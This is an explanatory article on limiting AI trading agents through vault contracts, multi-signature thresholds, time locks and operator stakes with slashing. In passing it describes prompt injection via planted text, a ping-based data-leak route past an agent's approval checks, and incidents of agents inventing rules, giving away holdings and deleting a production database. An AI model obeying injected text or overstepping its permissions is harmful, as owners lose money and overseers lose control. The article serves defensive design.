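# Smart contracts, multi-signature approval and staking penalties as constraints on AI trading agents

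## Trading agents, wallets and smart contracts

A trading agent is software in which a language model chooses and submits trades without a person choosing each one. The agents discussed here trade crypto-assets, which are digital tokens whose ownership is determined by entries on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single bank or company decides who owns what.

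*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) distinguishes three stages in the history of trading software on blockchains. At first, bots followed fixed rules. Then language models explained transactions or produced trading signals, while people or scripts kept control of the money. Now some agents sign transactions themselves. Gong treats this last step as a break because a wallet signature changes who owns assets, while a wrong signal moves nothing on its own.

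Several groups propose constraining such agents with rules that a blockchain enforces. Each rule acts at a particular point between the model's decision and the final transfer of money, so it helps to follow one trade from start to finish.

### The path of a trade

DX Terminal Pro, a trading event that ran for 21 days, offers an unusually well-documented case. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, describe how 3,505 agents traded their users' real ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, for twelve newly launched tokens. The trading took place on Base, a blockchain that the American crypto exchange Coinbase built. Users could set a strategy, pause the agent or withdraw idle money, but only the agent could choose an ordinary purchase or sale. A trade went like this:

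1. Some 12 to 15 times an hour, software assembled a prompt from the user's written strategy, five slider settings (risk preference, trade size and so on), market data, current holdings and a record of recent actions.
2. The model, a version of Qwen with 235 billion parameters, had to answer with exactly one command: buy, sell or observe.
3. Conventional software checked the command. It rejected unknown tokens, amounts larger than the balance, trades above the user's size cap and commands that made no sense.
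4. If the command passed, the software built a transaction, a short message that names a program on the blockchain and the amounts to exchange, and a private key signed it.
5. The network verified the signature and ran the program, which swapped the tokens.
6. The result entered the ledger. No bank could recall the payment, and no help desk could undo it.

Barton and colleagues, who built the system, report that 99.9% of submitted trades settled. That figure covers only steps 4 to 6 and excludes commands that the checks rejected. It also doesn't measure whether the trades were sensible.

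Other systems follow roughly the same steps but are less tightly integrated. In ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents, one set of modules adds wallet balances and price feeds to the prompt, the model picks an action such as a token swap, and another set of modules then updates the agent's memory. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, note that trading requires optional plugins, so some ElizaOS agents cannot execute transactions.

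### Keys, contracts, fees and prices

In practice, whoever can sign for a blockchain account controls it. Signing requires a private key, a secret number that software uses to compute a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key without learning the private key. Creating a new key pair requires no one's permission. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, counts this among the main attractions of blockchains for AI, because software cannot open a bank account in its own name but can generate a key pair and start transacting immediately.

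The same openness makes it dangerous to give a language model an ordinary private key. The network checks that the signature is valid and that the account can pay, but not who or what produced the signature or whether the transaction resembles earlier ones. An agent with the key can swap tokens, but it can also send the whole balance to a stranger or give another program standing permission to spend it. An instruction in the prompt such as "never withdraw" may make these actions less likely, but it doesn't limit what the key can do.

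One answer is to keep the money not in an ordinary account but in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them only when a transaction meets the conditions in its code. A vault is a smart contract that holds an owner's assets and accepts only the trades its rules allow. In DX Terminal Pro, the agent's side could request a swap from the vault but could not withdraw funds, change the settings or call other contracts. A delegated key, or session key, permits only listed actions for a limited time.

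Every transaction carries a fee, usually called gas, which pays for the network's work. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the gas for 136.7 million small payments on Base at about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Trading fees can be much higher. DX Terminal Pro took 2.3% of each swap, so an agent that bought $5,000 of a token and sold it straight back would lose about $227 even if the price never moved.

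The price does move, partly because of the trade itself. A decentralised exchange is a set of smart contracts that swap assets without a broker. Many such exchanges keep a pool of two assets and derive the price from the amounts in it. In the simplest design the product of the two amounts stays constant. Suppose a pool holds 200,000 dollars and 200,000 tokens, so that the quoted price is $1 and the product is 40 billion. A buyer pays in $5,000. The pool now holds $205,000 and must keep 40 billion ÷ 205,000, or about 195,122 tokens, which leaves 4,878 for the buyer at an average price of $1.025. A buyer who paid in $100,000 at once would get only 66,667 tokens, at an average of $1.50. (Both sums ignore fees.)

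Slippage is the gap between the price a trader expects and the price at which the trade executes. Other people can widen it. Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work on front-running, in which someone anticipates an agent's trade from its public wallet, buys first, and profits when the agent's purchase raises the price. A slippage limit cancels the trade if the gap exceeds a set percentage, so the protection depends on the percentage chosen. Against the $1 quote, a limit of 1% would stop both purchases above, while a limit of 50%, the loosest that DX Terminal Pro allowed, would let both through.

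A smart contract can use only information that is already on its blockchain. A rule based on a token's price on another exchange, for example, needs a service called an oracle to report that price. The agent may get its prices from a different feed that its operator chose, and the two sources may disagree.

### Four ways to lose $100,000

For example, an owner might put $100,000 into a vault for an agent to trade. The money is in a stablecoin, a token whose issuer pegs it to the dollar. An operator runs the agent and can change its model, prompt or code. The owner and operator are sometimes the same person, but here the operator is a separate firm that the owner has never met.

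*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey of more than 20 systems, describes threats including planted instructions, misuse of an agent's permissions, stolen keys and collusion among agents. For the owner of a single vault, it is more practical to group losses by who or what caused them, and there are four main causes.

The first is theft of the key, which lets a thief make transactions without the model. If the $100,000 sat in an ordinary account, the thief could empty it in one transaction. With a vault and a delegated key, the thief can request only what the agent could have requested.

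Outsiders can also manipulate the agent without taking its key. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text where the model will read it, such as in a web page or a token's description, and the model treats the text as an instruction. False prices can also mislead the agent. The ElizaOS team told Yu and colleagues that its original aim was to turn social sentiment, blockchain data and private information into trading signals. Such an agent routinely reads text written by strangers, and any trade that results from manipulation still has a valid signature.

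Trading agents also make mistakes when no attacker is involved, as the tests before the launch of DX Terminal Pro showed. In 57% of sell decisions, the model cited rules that nobody had given it, such as "Hierarchy rule #2"; rewording the prompt reduced this to 3%. When the price of a token called DOGPANTS crashed during an event that entitled its holders to compensation, the agents issued 4,938 sell orders in three hours, apparently because they had misread how the token worked.

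Finally, the operator may be dishonest. It could have the agent buy a token that the operator wants to sell, or replace the prompt without telling the owner. The owner would have little evidence of either. Yu and colleagues note that outsiders cannot inspect the plugin configuration of a deployed ElizaOS agent, and cannot tell from its wallet history whether the software started a trade or a person signed it by hand.

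All four can produce a validly signed, valid transaction, so the ledger alone is often not enough to tell them apart. A reasonable trade that happens to lose money is none of the four, though an angry owner may mistake it for the third or the fourth. Such losses are fairly common. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) compares one group of agents with retail traders on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange, in mid-August 2026. The agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for the retail traders, and only 15% of the agents active that week were in profit, compared with 53% of retail accounts. The win rates cover four days and 353 completed trades by the agents, so they may reflect a bad week.

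Besides limits in the vault itself, the proposals for protecting the owner use four devices. Multi-signature approval, or k-of-n approval, requires a transaction to have valid signatures from at least k of n listed keys. Co-signers, who are people or programs other than the agent, hold some of these keys. A stake is a deposit that the operator locks in a smart contract as security for good conduct. Slashing is the seizure of all or part of a stake after a verifier (a person, committee or program) has established a stated violation. A reputation score is a public rating of an agent that software computes from recorded feedback or past conduct.

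### How many agents trade?

Trading by AI agents was still small in late 2026, and part of it took place on company-run exchanges. Binance, the largest crypto exchange by volume, attributed 3.14% of its trading volume in the week ending 19 October 2026 to automated trades, according to The Block's *Binance Intelligence*. Binance sells tools for agents, and a language model did not necessarily choose the trades it calls "automated". Coinbase, its American rival, launched Coinbase for Agents in June. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports that on 11 November Coinbase added a maximum per trade, a cap over 24 hours and an automatic stop after a set percentage loss. Users turn trading back on in the Coinbase app, so they are trusting the company to apply the limits.

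AI agents handle modest sums on blockchains. The DX Terminal Pro agents traded about $20 million in three weeks. Yu and colleagues examined ten prominent projects that advertised AI investment agents and found that only three actively traded pooled funds. One of these, the Eliza agent, managed $138,957 at the end of November 2025, not much more than the vault in the example. Investors had at one point valued the tokens of such projects at over $3 billion in total.

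Agents with wallets are more common than agents that trade. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, told The National that its marketplace had 9,000 agents able to transact with one another by the end of June (*AI could soon handle more than half of crypto transactions*, 2026). The article's headline is a bet by Trust Wallet's chief executive about the next few years.

The reported numbers for payments are much larger. x402 is a Coinbase protocol that lets software pay for web services in stablecoins. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million x402 transactions on Base by the end of September 2026. Over 87% of the payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents, according to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*. These payments are purchases of data and computing, not trades, and an agent that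 can spend two cents on a price feed may have no authority over anyone's savings.

The payment count is also a poor guide to payments by agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks like any other authorised USDC transfer on the blockchain, so counting such transfers gives only an upper bound. Ling and colleagues counted only transfers relayed by known x402 payment processors, then traced where the money went. They found 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. Of these, 21.2% were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Three wallets made some 27 million self-payments in November 2025, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. A further 63.8% of payments stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets. Some of those may be a legitimate platform's internal bookkeeping,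 so Ling and colleagues give only a range for genuine independent commerce, from $187,861 to $20.3 million. Inflating the count costs those who benefit almost nothing, since the payment processor pays the gas fees.

Estimates of total payment value depend just as heavily on what the analyst includes. Visa's *agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's "adjusted" volume at about $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions since May 2025. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, found $2.59 billion across five blockchains in August 2026, but 88% of it ran through a single contract that moves assets between chains. Bitquery attributed 71% of that month's payments to agents, and those payments totaled about $57,000. One wallet on Base had been buying the same item roughly three times a second since mid-July, at about $0.007 each. At that rate it would have spent about $56,000 in August, nearly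 as much as the total for agents.

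## The case for contract limits and multi-signature approval

On 9 March 2026 Consensys, the company behind the Ethereum wallet MetaMask, sent a letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was collecting public comments on how to secure AI agents. The company's account of the letter, *AI Agents Are Handling Real Money* (2026), describes an agent as software with delegated authority and names abuse of that authority as the key risk. This can happen without a break-in, because the agent "just needs to be wrong, or subtly manipulated, while holding real authority".

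Much work on AI safety tries to make such errors rarer. Supporters of contract limits don't object to that, but they also want to keep the loss small when the model makes an error. Something other than the model therefore has to stop a bad trade before it executes, because nobody can recall a blockchain payment. For this reason, Consensys asked NIST to separate agents that hold an unrestricted private key from agents that act under a revocable delegation with fixed limits. Even if both agents run the same model with the same prompt, the owner can lose all $100,000 through one bad signature with the unrestricted key, but only the amount the delegation allows with the other agent.

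Consensys has a commercial interest, since one of the remedies its letter recommends is MetaMask's own delegation software. But people who don't sell wallets have arrived at much the same design.

### The model as an untrusted component

Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed more than 80 substantive comments to NIST in *Securing AI Agent Systems*. Perplexity, CrowdStrike, Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all argued for at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. A deterministic layer always gives the same answer to the same request in the same circumstances, which no one can promise of a language model. Two think tanks cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time. NIST's own review, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), found wide agreement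 that established security principles still apply to agents, though they need adapting.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, three American universities and two security groups, is the fullest statement of the position. It compares the model to a program running on an operating system. The operating system gives a program only the permissions its task needs and checks each request for a file or a network connection against a policy, without trying to establish whether the program is well behaved. A component called a reference monitor does the checking, and it protects the system only if every request must pass through it and the program cannot tamper with it.

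A vault comes close to meeting both conditions. The contract holds the money, so the agent can reach it only through the contract, and the agent cannot rewrite the contract's code. This holds only if nobody gives the agent a second key with wider powers, such as the one that changes the vault's settings. If the operator holds that key, the limits protect the owner from the agent but not from the operator.

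The researchers want the policy to hold whether a forbidden action comes from an outside attacker, an error by the model or a misaligned objective. This appeals to vault owners because stolen keys, manipulation, mistakes and dishonest operators look alike on the ledger, and a $2,000 cap stops a $50,000 trade without anyone having to identify the cause. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) makes the same argument using the example of an office worker, who may fall for a phishing email. A sensible company sets up its computers to stay secure when that happens.

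*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges a gap in the argument: enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy captures what the user wanted. The paper's study of eleven real attacks on agents also suggests that trading limits would be of little use against information leaks. At least six of the attacks involved excessive permissions, which a vault can reduce, but all eleven involved information reaching someone who should not have had it. If an agent lets an outsider learn of its next purchase, that person can try to buy first, even though the agent has broken no rule about amounts or tokens.

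### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde accidentally gave away its entire holding of a token. It had been buying small amounts and sending them to users of the social network X. According to the developer's account, reported in SolanaFloor's *AI Agent Accidentally Gifts Entire $441K Memecoin Holdings*, a session reset then erased the agent's conversation history. The agent reconstructed its habit of buying tokens and giving them away, but not the fact that it already held about 52 million of them. It bought a few more, checked its balance, mistook the 52 million for the new purchase and sent them all to a stranger.

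SolanaFloor puts the loss at $441,000, while Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, puts it at about $250,000. According to Edge & Node's *The $450,000 Lesson No One Asked For*, the recipient sold almost at once and made only around $40,000 before the buyers ran out. Because the token had so few buyers, the sale proceeds are probably the best guide to what the holding could have fetched that day.

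Edge & Node, a blockchain software company, acknowledges that the incident may have been a publicity stunt, but says the agent had no hard limit on transaction size. A cap of $2,000 would have blocked the transfer at any of these valuations. A prompt instruction such as "never give away more than $500" might well have failed, because the agent was treating the transfer as a small gift. The cap would still have worked, because a contract checks the amount in the request regardless of the agent's memory of where the tokens came from.

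The other obvious control is a list of approved recipients, but it would have suited this agent poorly because the agent's purpose was to give tokens to strangers. An agent that only trades never needs to pay strangers, so its owner can forbid such payments.

### What the contract checks

For example, the owner of the $100,000 vault might adopt the following rules. The agent may swap tokens but not withdraw anything. It may trade at most $2,000 at a time and $10,000 a day, with a slippage limit of 1%. Any trade above either cap needs signatures from two of three people whom the owner has chosen. The agent now asks to buy $2,000 worth of a token, and the contract runs through six checks:

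1. It works out from the signature which key produced the request, and looks for that key on its list. A serial number in the request prevents anyone from submitting the same signed message twice.
2. It reads which function the request would call. A swap on a named exchange passes. A withdrawal fails, and so does a grant of permission for another program to spend the vault's money. The contract also requires the exchange to deliver the purchased tokens to the vault.
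3. It compares the token with the owner's list of permitted tokens.
4. It compares the amount with the $2,000 cap, then adds it to the day's running total and compares the sum with $10,000.
5. It calculates the smallest number of tokens that the vault should receive at a slippage of 1%. If the exchange delivers fewer, the contract cancels the swap as if it had never begun.
6. It compares the time on the blockchain with the date on which the agent's permission expires.

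The order makes little difference to safety, because a request must pass all six. Programmers usually put the cheap checks first to save gas.

Several of these checks are easy to get wrong. The second must cover the recipient of a swap, because many exchanges let the caller name the account that receives the purchased tokens. If the contract permits swaps without checking the recipient, the agent can spend the vault's dollars and have the tokens delivered to a thief, which amounts to a withdrawal. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar hole in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to strangers, but not before running "ping", a command for testing network connections. An attacker could use ping to send out passwords and keys.

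The token list matters because anyone can create a token and open a market in it. Without the list, an attacker could sell the vault a worthless token in amounts that stay within every other limit.

The effect of the daily cap depends on how the contract defines a day. If the running total resets at midnight, an agent can trade $10,000 at 23:59 and another $10,000 two minutes later. Capping the total over the previous 24 hours prevents this, but the contract must then store and add up more records, which costs gas. Sales are also harder to cap than purchases. When the agent buys, it pays in stablecoins, so the contract can read the dollar amount directly. When it sells, the contract needs a price to calculate the tokens' dollar value.

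The slippage check also needs a reference price, and the choice of price can decide whether a trade goes through. In the earlier example of a pool with $200,000 and 200,000 tokens, a $2,000 purchase yields 1,980 tokens at an average of $1.01, right at the 1% limit. It also raises the pool's quoted price to about $1.02. If the agent immediately buys another $2,000 of tokens, a contract that uses the pool's new quote as its reference will again calculate slippage of about 1% and allow the trade, while one that still uses an independent price of $1.00 will cancel it because the vault would be paying about 3% too much.

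A program can apply all of these rules without judgement. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "never send money to account 183509", which a program can check, with "never send money to people I don't like", which someone has to interpret. Caps and approved recipients are rules of the first kind. No vault can enforce "buy only tokens with good prospects" as written, because that rule also needs interpretation.

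### Delegated keys on Ethereum

The first check works only if the vault can recognise a key with limited powers. This wasn't easy on Ethereum originally, which had ordinary accounts, each controlled by one private key, and contract accounts, controlled by code. Only an ordinary account could start a transaction.

ERC-4337, a standard for contract-based accounts, gets around this. The agent signs a request instead of an ordinary transaction. A service called a bundler gathers these requests, pays the gas in advance and submits them to a shared contract, which calls the validation code in the owner's account. The owner or the wallet's developer can write that code to accept any proof they choose, such as a signature from an agent's delegated key or from two of three people, and to attach an expiry date. Agrawal, in *Consensys Warns Regulators of Risks From AI Controlled Crypto Wallets*, says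 this standard largely made agent-operated accounts possible.

Before EIP-7702 became part of Ethereum in May 2025, people with an ordinary account had to move their assets to a new contract account to benefit from contract limits. Now the owner can sign an authorisation that attaches a contract's code to the existing account, which keeps its address and assets. The original private key still has full power over the account, so the limits don't constrain an agent that has that key.

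ERC-7715 standardises how software requests a delegation. A trading service might ask the owner's wallet for permission to spend up to 10,000 USDC a day for 30 days. The wallet displays the request in a standard form, and the owner approves or refuses it. Services therefore do not need separate code for each wallet. The standard covers only the request, so the contract behind the wallet still has to apply the limit.

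The owner can revoke such a delegation without moving any money. But revocation takes effect only once the network has recorded it, and a thief using a program can trade faster than a person can respond. The daily cap limits the losses until the revocation takes effect.

Consensys released contracts and tools for delegation well before the current wave of trading agents. Its *MetaMask Delegation Toolkit Launches to Re-imagine Web3 User Experience* (2024) presented them mainly as a way to make blockchain applications easier to use. The company has since built a wallet specifically for agents. The Block's *MetaMask debuts Agent Wallet giving AI bots self-custody access to Ethereum* reports that the wallet applies preset rules, including daily spending limits. MetaMask's *Agent Wallet* documentation also describes a scan for known threats and a compulsory simulation, run before anyone signs,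 of how a transaction would change the account's balances and permissions. Simulation can reveal side effects that nobody anticipated when writing the rules, but it cannot guarantee the result, because other people's trades may change the price between the simulation and the execution.

### Approval by several key holders

Even when the limits are set carefully, the key that can change them is very powerful. The owner may also want the vault to make an occasional $20,000 trade. Multi-signature approval requires several people to agree before the limits are changed or a trade that large is made.

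Ray and Saraswathi (2025) note in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* that Bitcoin's original implementation already allowed transactions that needed more than one signature. They compare this to a submarine that can launch only when both the captain and the first officer authorise it. The usual schemes today are 2-of-3, where any two of three keys can approve a transaction, and 3-of-5. With a 2-of-3 scheme, an owner who loses one key can still recover the money, and a thief who steals one key cannot spend it.

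On Ethereum, a multi-signature contract stores the list of n permitted signers and the number of them, k, who must approve a transaction. Each co-signer signs a short code computed from the exact transaction, including the destination, the amount and a serial number. The contract identifies who made each signature, discards duplicates and signatures from anyone not on the list, and executes the transaction if at least k signers remain. If someone changes the amount from $20,000 to $90,000 after the co-signers have signed, the code changes too and their signatures no longer match.

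Ray and Saraswathi use the term "threshold signature" for any such scheme, but cryptographers usually reserve it for a technique in which each participant holds only a share of a private key. Any k participants can jointly compute a single ordinary signature. The blockchain records one signature from one account, so the technique works even where nobody can install a custom contract.

Separate signatures reveal more to outsiders than threshold signing does. Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues (2017), in *BlockSci*, showed that multi-signature transactions on Bitcoin expose who must approve a payment, and that this harms the privacy even of people who don't use them. Threshold signing conceals this information. It also lets participants replace their shares periodically, which makes previously stolen shares useless, whereas a leaked key in a multi-signature scheme remains dangerous until someone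 removes it from the list of approved keys. Porechna (2026), who works for EternaX Labs, proposes combining the two approaches in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*. Each person would provide an ordinary signature, and the group would jointly compute a code from a separate set of secrets, so a thief would need to steal both the signing keys and the secrets. The design is intended for rare, high-value operations.

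Separate signatures seem the better choice for the vault in the example, because the owner will want to know who approved a bad trade, and a list of signatures shows this immediately.

### Choosing k and n

If a thief obtains each key independently with probability p, the chance of obtaining at least k of n keys is given by the binomial formula:

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up for every i from k to n

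C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys out of n. Suppose p is 5% over the life of the vault. Under 2-of-3 approval, the thief can succeed by getting exactly two keys, with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.7125%, or all three, with probability 0.05³ = 0.0125%. The total is 0.725%, compared with 5% for a single key.

The same formula gives the chance that the legitimate signers cannot approve something. If each is unavailable 10% of the time, a 2-of-3 scheme fails when two or three are unavailable, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time.

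| Scheme | Thief can approve (5% risk per key) | Owners cannot approve (10% absence per signer) |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.725% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 27.1% |

Both 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 approval protect better than a single key against theft and loss of access. Requiring every signature is safest against theft but often leaves the owner unable to access the funds. If a successful thief takes everything, the expected loss on a $100,000 vault falls from $5,000 with one key to $725 under 2-of-3 and about $116 under 3-of-5.

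These figures assume that the keys are exposed independently, but three keys on three phones in the same house can be stolen in one burglary. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single event exposes every key, on top of the separate risks. The chance of theft then rises to about 1.7% under 2-of-3 and 1.1% under 3-of-5. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 therefore cuts the risk by only about a third, instead of by more than four-fifths. The owner would do better to store the three existing keys in different places and on different kinds of device, which could bring the risk back towards 0.725%.

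Ray and Saraswathi look for the best threshold with a small economic model. Let V be the value of the funds, P the probability that the owner can still gather enough signatures, and Q the probability that an attacker can. Their expected loss is

½ × V × P × Q + V × (1 − P)

If both sides can sign, the model treats the outcome as a coin toss, and if the owner cannot sign, everything is lost. A higher threshold lowers both P and Q. Two further parameters, a and b, measure how steeply the owner's and the attacker's chances fall as the threshold rises. The best threshold, as a fraction of all keys, is √((b − a) ÷ ab). For the plotted values, a = 1 and b = 2.5, this is about 0.77, close to 3-of-4. These values are illustrative, not measured.

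Counterintuitively, the best signature threshold in the model rises when the owner buys a safe for the keys. The safe makes a high threshold more effective against thieves without reducing the owner's access.

The model was built for savings, so Ray and Saraswathi assume that a missing signature means a permanently lost key and count all the money as lost. In a trading vault, a co-signer may only be asleep, in which case the vault misses a trade. An owner can therefore reasonably require more signatures for large trades than the model would suggest, provided there is an easier way to recover the funds if keys are lost. These calculations don't cover a co-signer whose key is safe but who signs a bad trade.

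### Large trades and changes to the rules

People cannot approve everything an agent does. The agents in DX Terminal Pro each made roughly 290 to 360 decisions a day. Even if only a tenth of these led to a trade, two people would have to review about 30 trades a day for each agent, at all hours. A tiered rule lets the agent make small trades alone and requires signatures only above a set amount. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that several companies had recommended to NIST that human oversight increase with the stakes. Docusign's example was an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint.

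The daily cap keeps an agent from avoiding the tiers. With only a limit of $2,000 per trade, an agent could spend $40,000 in 20 purchases without needing a signature. With a daily cap of $10,000, two people must sign for the sixth such purchase of the day.

Tiers can also be more finely graded. Porechna's design allows the required number of signatures to rise with the value of the transaction, and it can keep a cumulative limit without showing any single participant the current balance. MetaMask's agent wallet uses a simpler form, which Unlock Blockchain reports triggers a two-factor prompt or an email confirmation when a transaction falls outside the user's limits or a scan marks it as high-risk. That may well catch an accident like Lobstar Wilde's. But an emailed confirmation isn't a signature that a contract can count, so the owner has to trust whoever runs the check.

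Time locks suit decisions that can wait. A contract with a time lock records an approved request publicly but carries it out only after a delay, say 48 hours, during which an authorised person can cancel it. The delay would ruin most trades, because the price will have moved by then. It works much better for changes to the vault itself, such as a higher cap, a new permitted token, a new co-signer or a large withdrawal. Suppose a thief steals two of the three human keys and asks to send the whole $100,000 elsewhere. The time lock gives the third signer two days to notice the request and cancel it, whereas without one the money would be gone within seconds.

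If cancelling a change also takes two signatures, the third signer can't stop a change the other two have approved. Letting any one signer cancel solves this, but then a single stolen key or stubborn co-signer can block every change indefinitely. Blocked changes are usually the lesser problem, because the money stays in the vault while people resolve it. The delay helps only if somebody is monitoring the vault.

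Ray and Saraswathi use "time lock" differently, to mean a rule that lowers the number of required signatures after a long period. A 3-of-5 scheme might become 2-of-5 after several years, so that losing a few keys doesn't permanently freeze the money. This rule provides the easier route to recovery mentioned above, but it doesn't give anyone a chance to cancel anything.

### What the limits leave exposed

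The vault's rules cap how much the owner can lose to slippage. The agent may trade $10,000 a day, and each trade may execute at most 1% worse than the reference price. Slippage can therefore cost the owner no more than $100 a day, or $700 a week, even if a thief holds the agent's key or an attacker fully controls the model. The same thief could empty an ordinary account in a single transaction. This very large improvement is the best argument for contract limits.

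The $100 figure depends on the reference price. If an attacker can shift that price by 20%, the contract will measure slippage from the wrong price and may approve a trade that costs the vault 20% of its value.

Trading fees add to the losses from slippage, and the slippage limit doesn't restrict them if the contract deducts the exchange's fee before calculating the expected number of tokens. At the 2.3% that DX Terminal Pro charged, $10,000 of daily trading would cost $230 in fees, more than twice the slippage allowance. An agent that traded this much every day for no good reason could lose about $6,900 a month in fees without breaking any rules.

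The six checks don't limit market losses either. The agent could spend $10,000 a day on one permitted token and have the entire vault invested in it after ten days. If the token then fell by 60%, the owner would lose $60,000, even though all 50 trades had passed every check. A cap on the share of the vault held in any one token would reduce this risk, but the contract would need another price to enforce it.

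The daily cap can increase the owner's losses in a crash. An agent with $100,000 in a falling token can sell only $10,000 worth a day unless two co-signers are available to approve larger sales. The owner could exempt sales into stablecoins from the cap so that the agent could sell everything immediately. At 1% slippage, a malicious sale of the whole holding would then cost about $1,000, compared with $100 for a day's sales under the cap. For most owners, the exemption is probably worth that risk.

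## The case for stakes and reputation scores

An operator can cheat the owner of the $100,000 vault without breaking any of the vault's rules. Suppose the token in the earlier pool, which holds $200,000 and 200,000 tokens, is on the owner's list. The operator spends $5,000 of its own money on the token, which raises the price. It then has the agent buy $10,000 worth for the vault in five trades, which raises the price further. The operator then sells its own tokens. Ignoring fees, it makes $493, and the vault loses the same amount if it sells its tokens next. All five trades stay within both caps and pass a 1% slippage check that uses the pool's own quote.

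An independent reference price would stop this version of the trick. But the operator can look for another token or pattern of trades, and the purchase that reveals the scheme comes from a wallet the vault doesn't control. Supporters of stakes and reputation scores conclude that no list of limits can foresee every harm. Besides setting limits, they would review what the agent did and make the operator lose money and future business for misconduct.

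*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six ways for agents to establish trust and finds none sufficient alone. It calls hard limits "non-negotiables" for language-model agents, but notes that tight limits make agents less useful and that harm can still pass through permitted channels. It recommends requiring cryptographic proof and deposits for high-impact actions, with reputation as a supplement. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft Ethereum standard that lets agents rate and check one another, calls for "security proportional to value at risk". EigenCloud's *A verifiable cloud for the agentic era*, written by the developers of the deposit-pooling system EigenLayer, says "slashable stake" should help insure commerce among agents.

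A staking penalty falls on the operator, since a model has no savings to lose. The operator picks the model, writes the prompt and decides how much testing to pay for. Hu and Rong expect repeated penalties to encourage safer prompts and more self-checking, so a stake could reduce honest mistakes as well as fraud.

### Where slashing comes from

Slashing, which means taking some or all of a deposit as a penalty, began in proof-of-stake blockchains. These rely on validators, computers whose owners lock up a deposit for the right to propose and approve blocks of transactions. Ethereum requires at least 32 ether. The network slashes a validator that signs two different blocks for the same position in the chain, because this could help someone spend the same coins twice, once in each version of the chain.

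Signing two different blocks for the same position leaves unusually good evidence. Every block has a header that gives its position, and the validator signs the header with its private key. Two headers with the same position, different contents and valid signatures from the same key prove the offence. Any computer can check them without knowing who runs the validator, and nobody can forge them without the key. The penalty applies regardless of intent, and some slashed validators belonged to honest people who had run the same key on two machines as a backup.

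Penalties vary widely between networks. Since an upgrade in May 2025, Ethereum's initial penalty has been 1/4,096 of the validator's balance, or about 0.008 ether from a 32-ether deposit. About 18 days later, the validator also loses a fraction of its deposit roughly equal to three times the share of all staked ether that the network slashed in the surrounding 36 days. A lone offender, whose offence was probably an accident, therefore loses little, while offenders who together hold a third of the stake lose everything. The Cosmos Hub, another proof-of-stake network, takes a flat 5% for double signing and permanently bars the validator. Cardano doesn't slash deposits, so a badly run validator only misses out on rewards.

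A bad trade leaves much weaker evidence, because it has one valid signature and nothing on the ledger contradicts it. Anyone who wants to slash an agent's operator must first define what counts as a violation and often needs someone to judge whether one occurred.

### Slashing an agent's operator

Suppose the operator in the example locks up $20,000 and promises not to trade any token from its own wallets within 24 hours of the vault's buying it. This rule covers the scheme above, which the vault could not block. The procedure would go like this:

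1. The operator deposits the $20,000 in a smart contract and registers the addresses of its wallets. It can withdraw the deposit only after a waiting period, so it cannot cheat and then take the money out before anyone notices.
2. The contract fixes the forbidden conduct, the acceptable evidence, the penalty and the deadlines before the agent makes its first trade.
3. The agent trades, and the ledger records its trades and the operator's. For actions that happen elsewhere, software has to produce signed receipts.
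4. Someone, probably the owner, notices that the operator sold the token two hours after the vault bought it. The claimant files a challenge, which consists of the two transactions and a bond of, say, $500. A false accusation forfeits the bond.
5. The operator has a fixed time to dispute the claim. If it does, a verifier rules.
6. If the claim succeeds, the contract takes the penalty from the stake and pays the victim. If it fails, the stake stays intact, and the operator gets it back when the agreement ends.

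In *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) present Recourse, a system of this kind that they built for agents that change databases, code repositories and cloud services. They cite an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database during a code freeze. Permission checks control which actions an agent may take, but they don't determine who pays when a permitted action goes wrong.

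Recourse grades evidence by who can vouch for it. Records that anyone can recompute from public blockchain data rank highest, followed by receipts signed by an outside provider. Either can support a payout without a hearing if nobody objects. A receipt signed by software the operator controls goes to an arbitrator. By this scale, a trade's ledger entries would be excellent evidence, and the operator's own log of the agent's prompt would be fairly weak.

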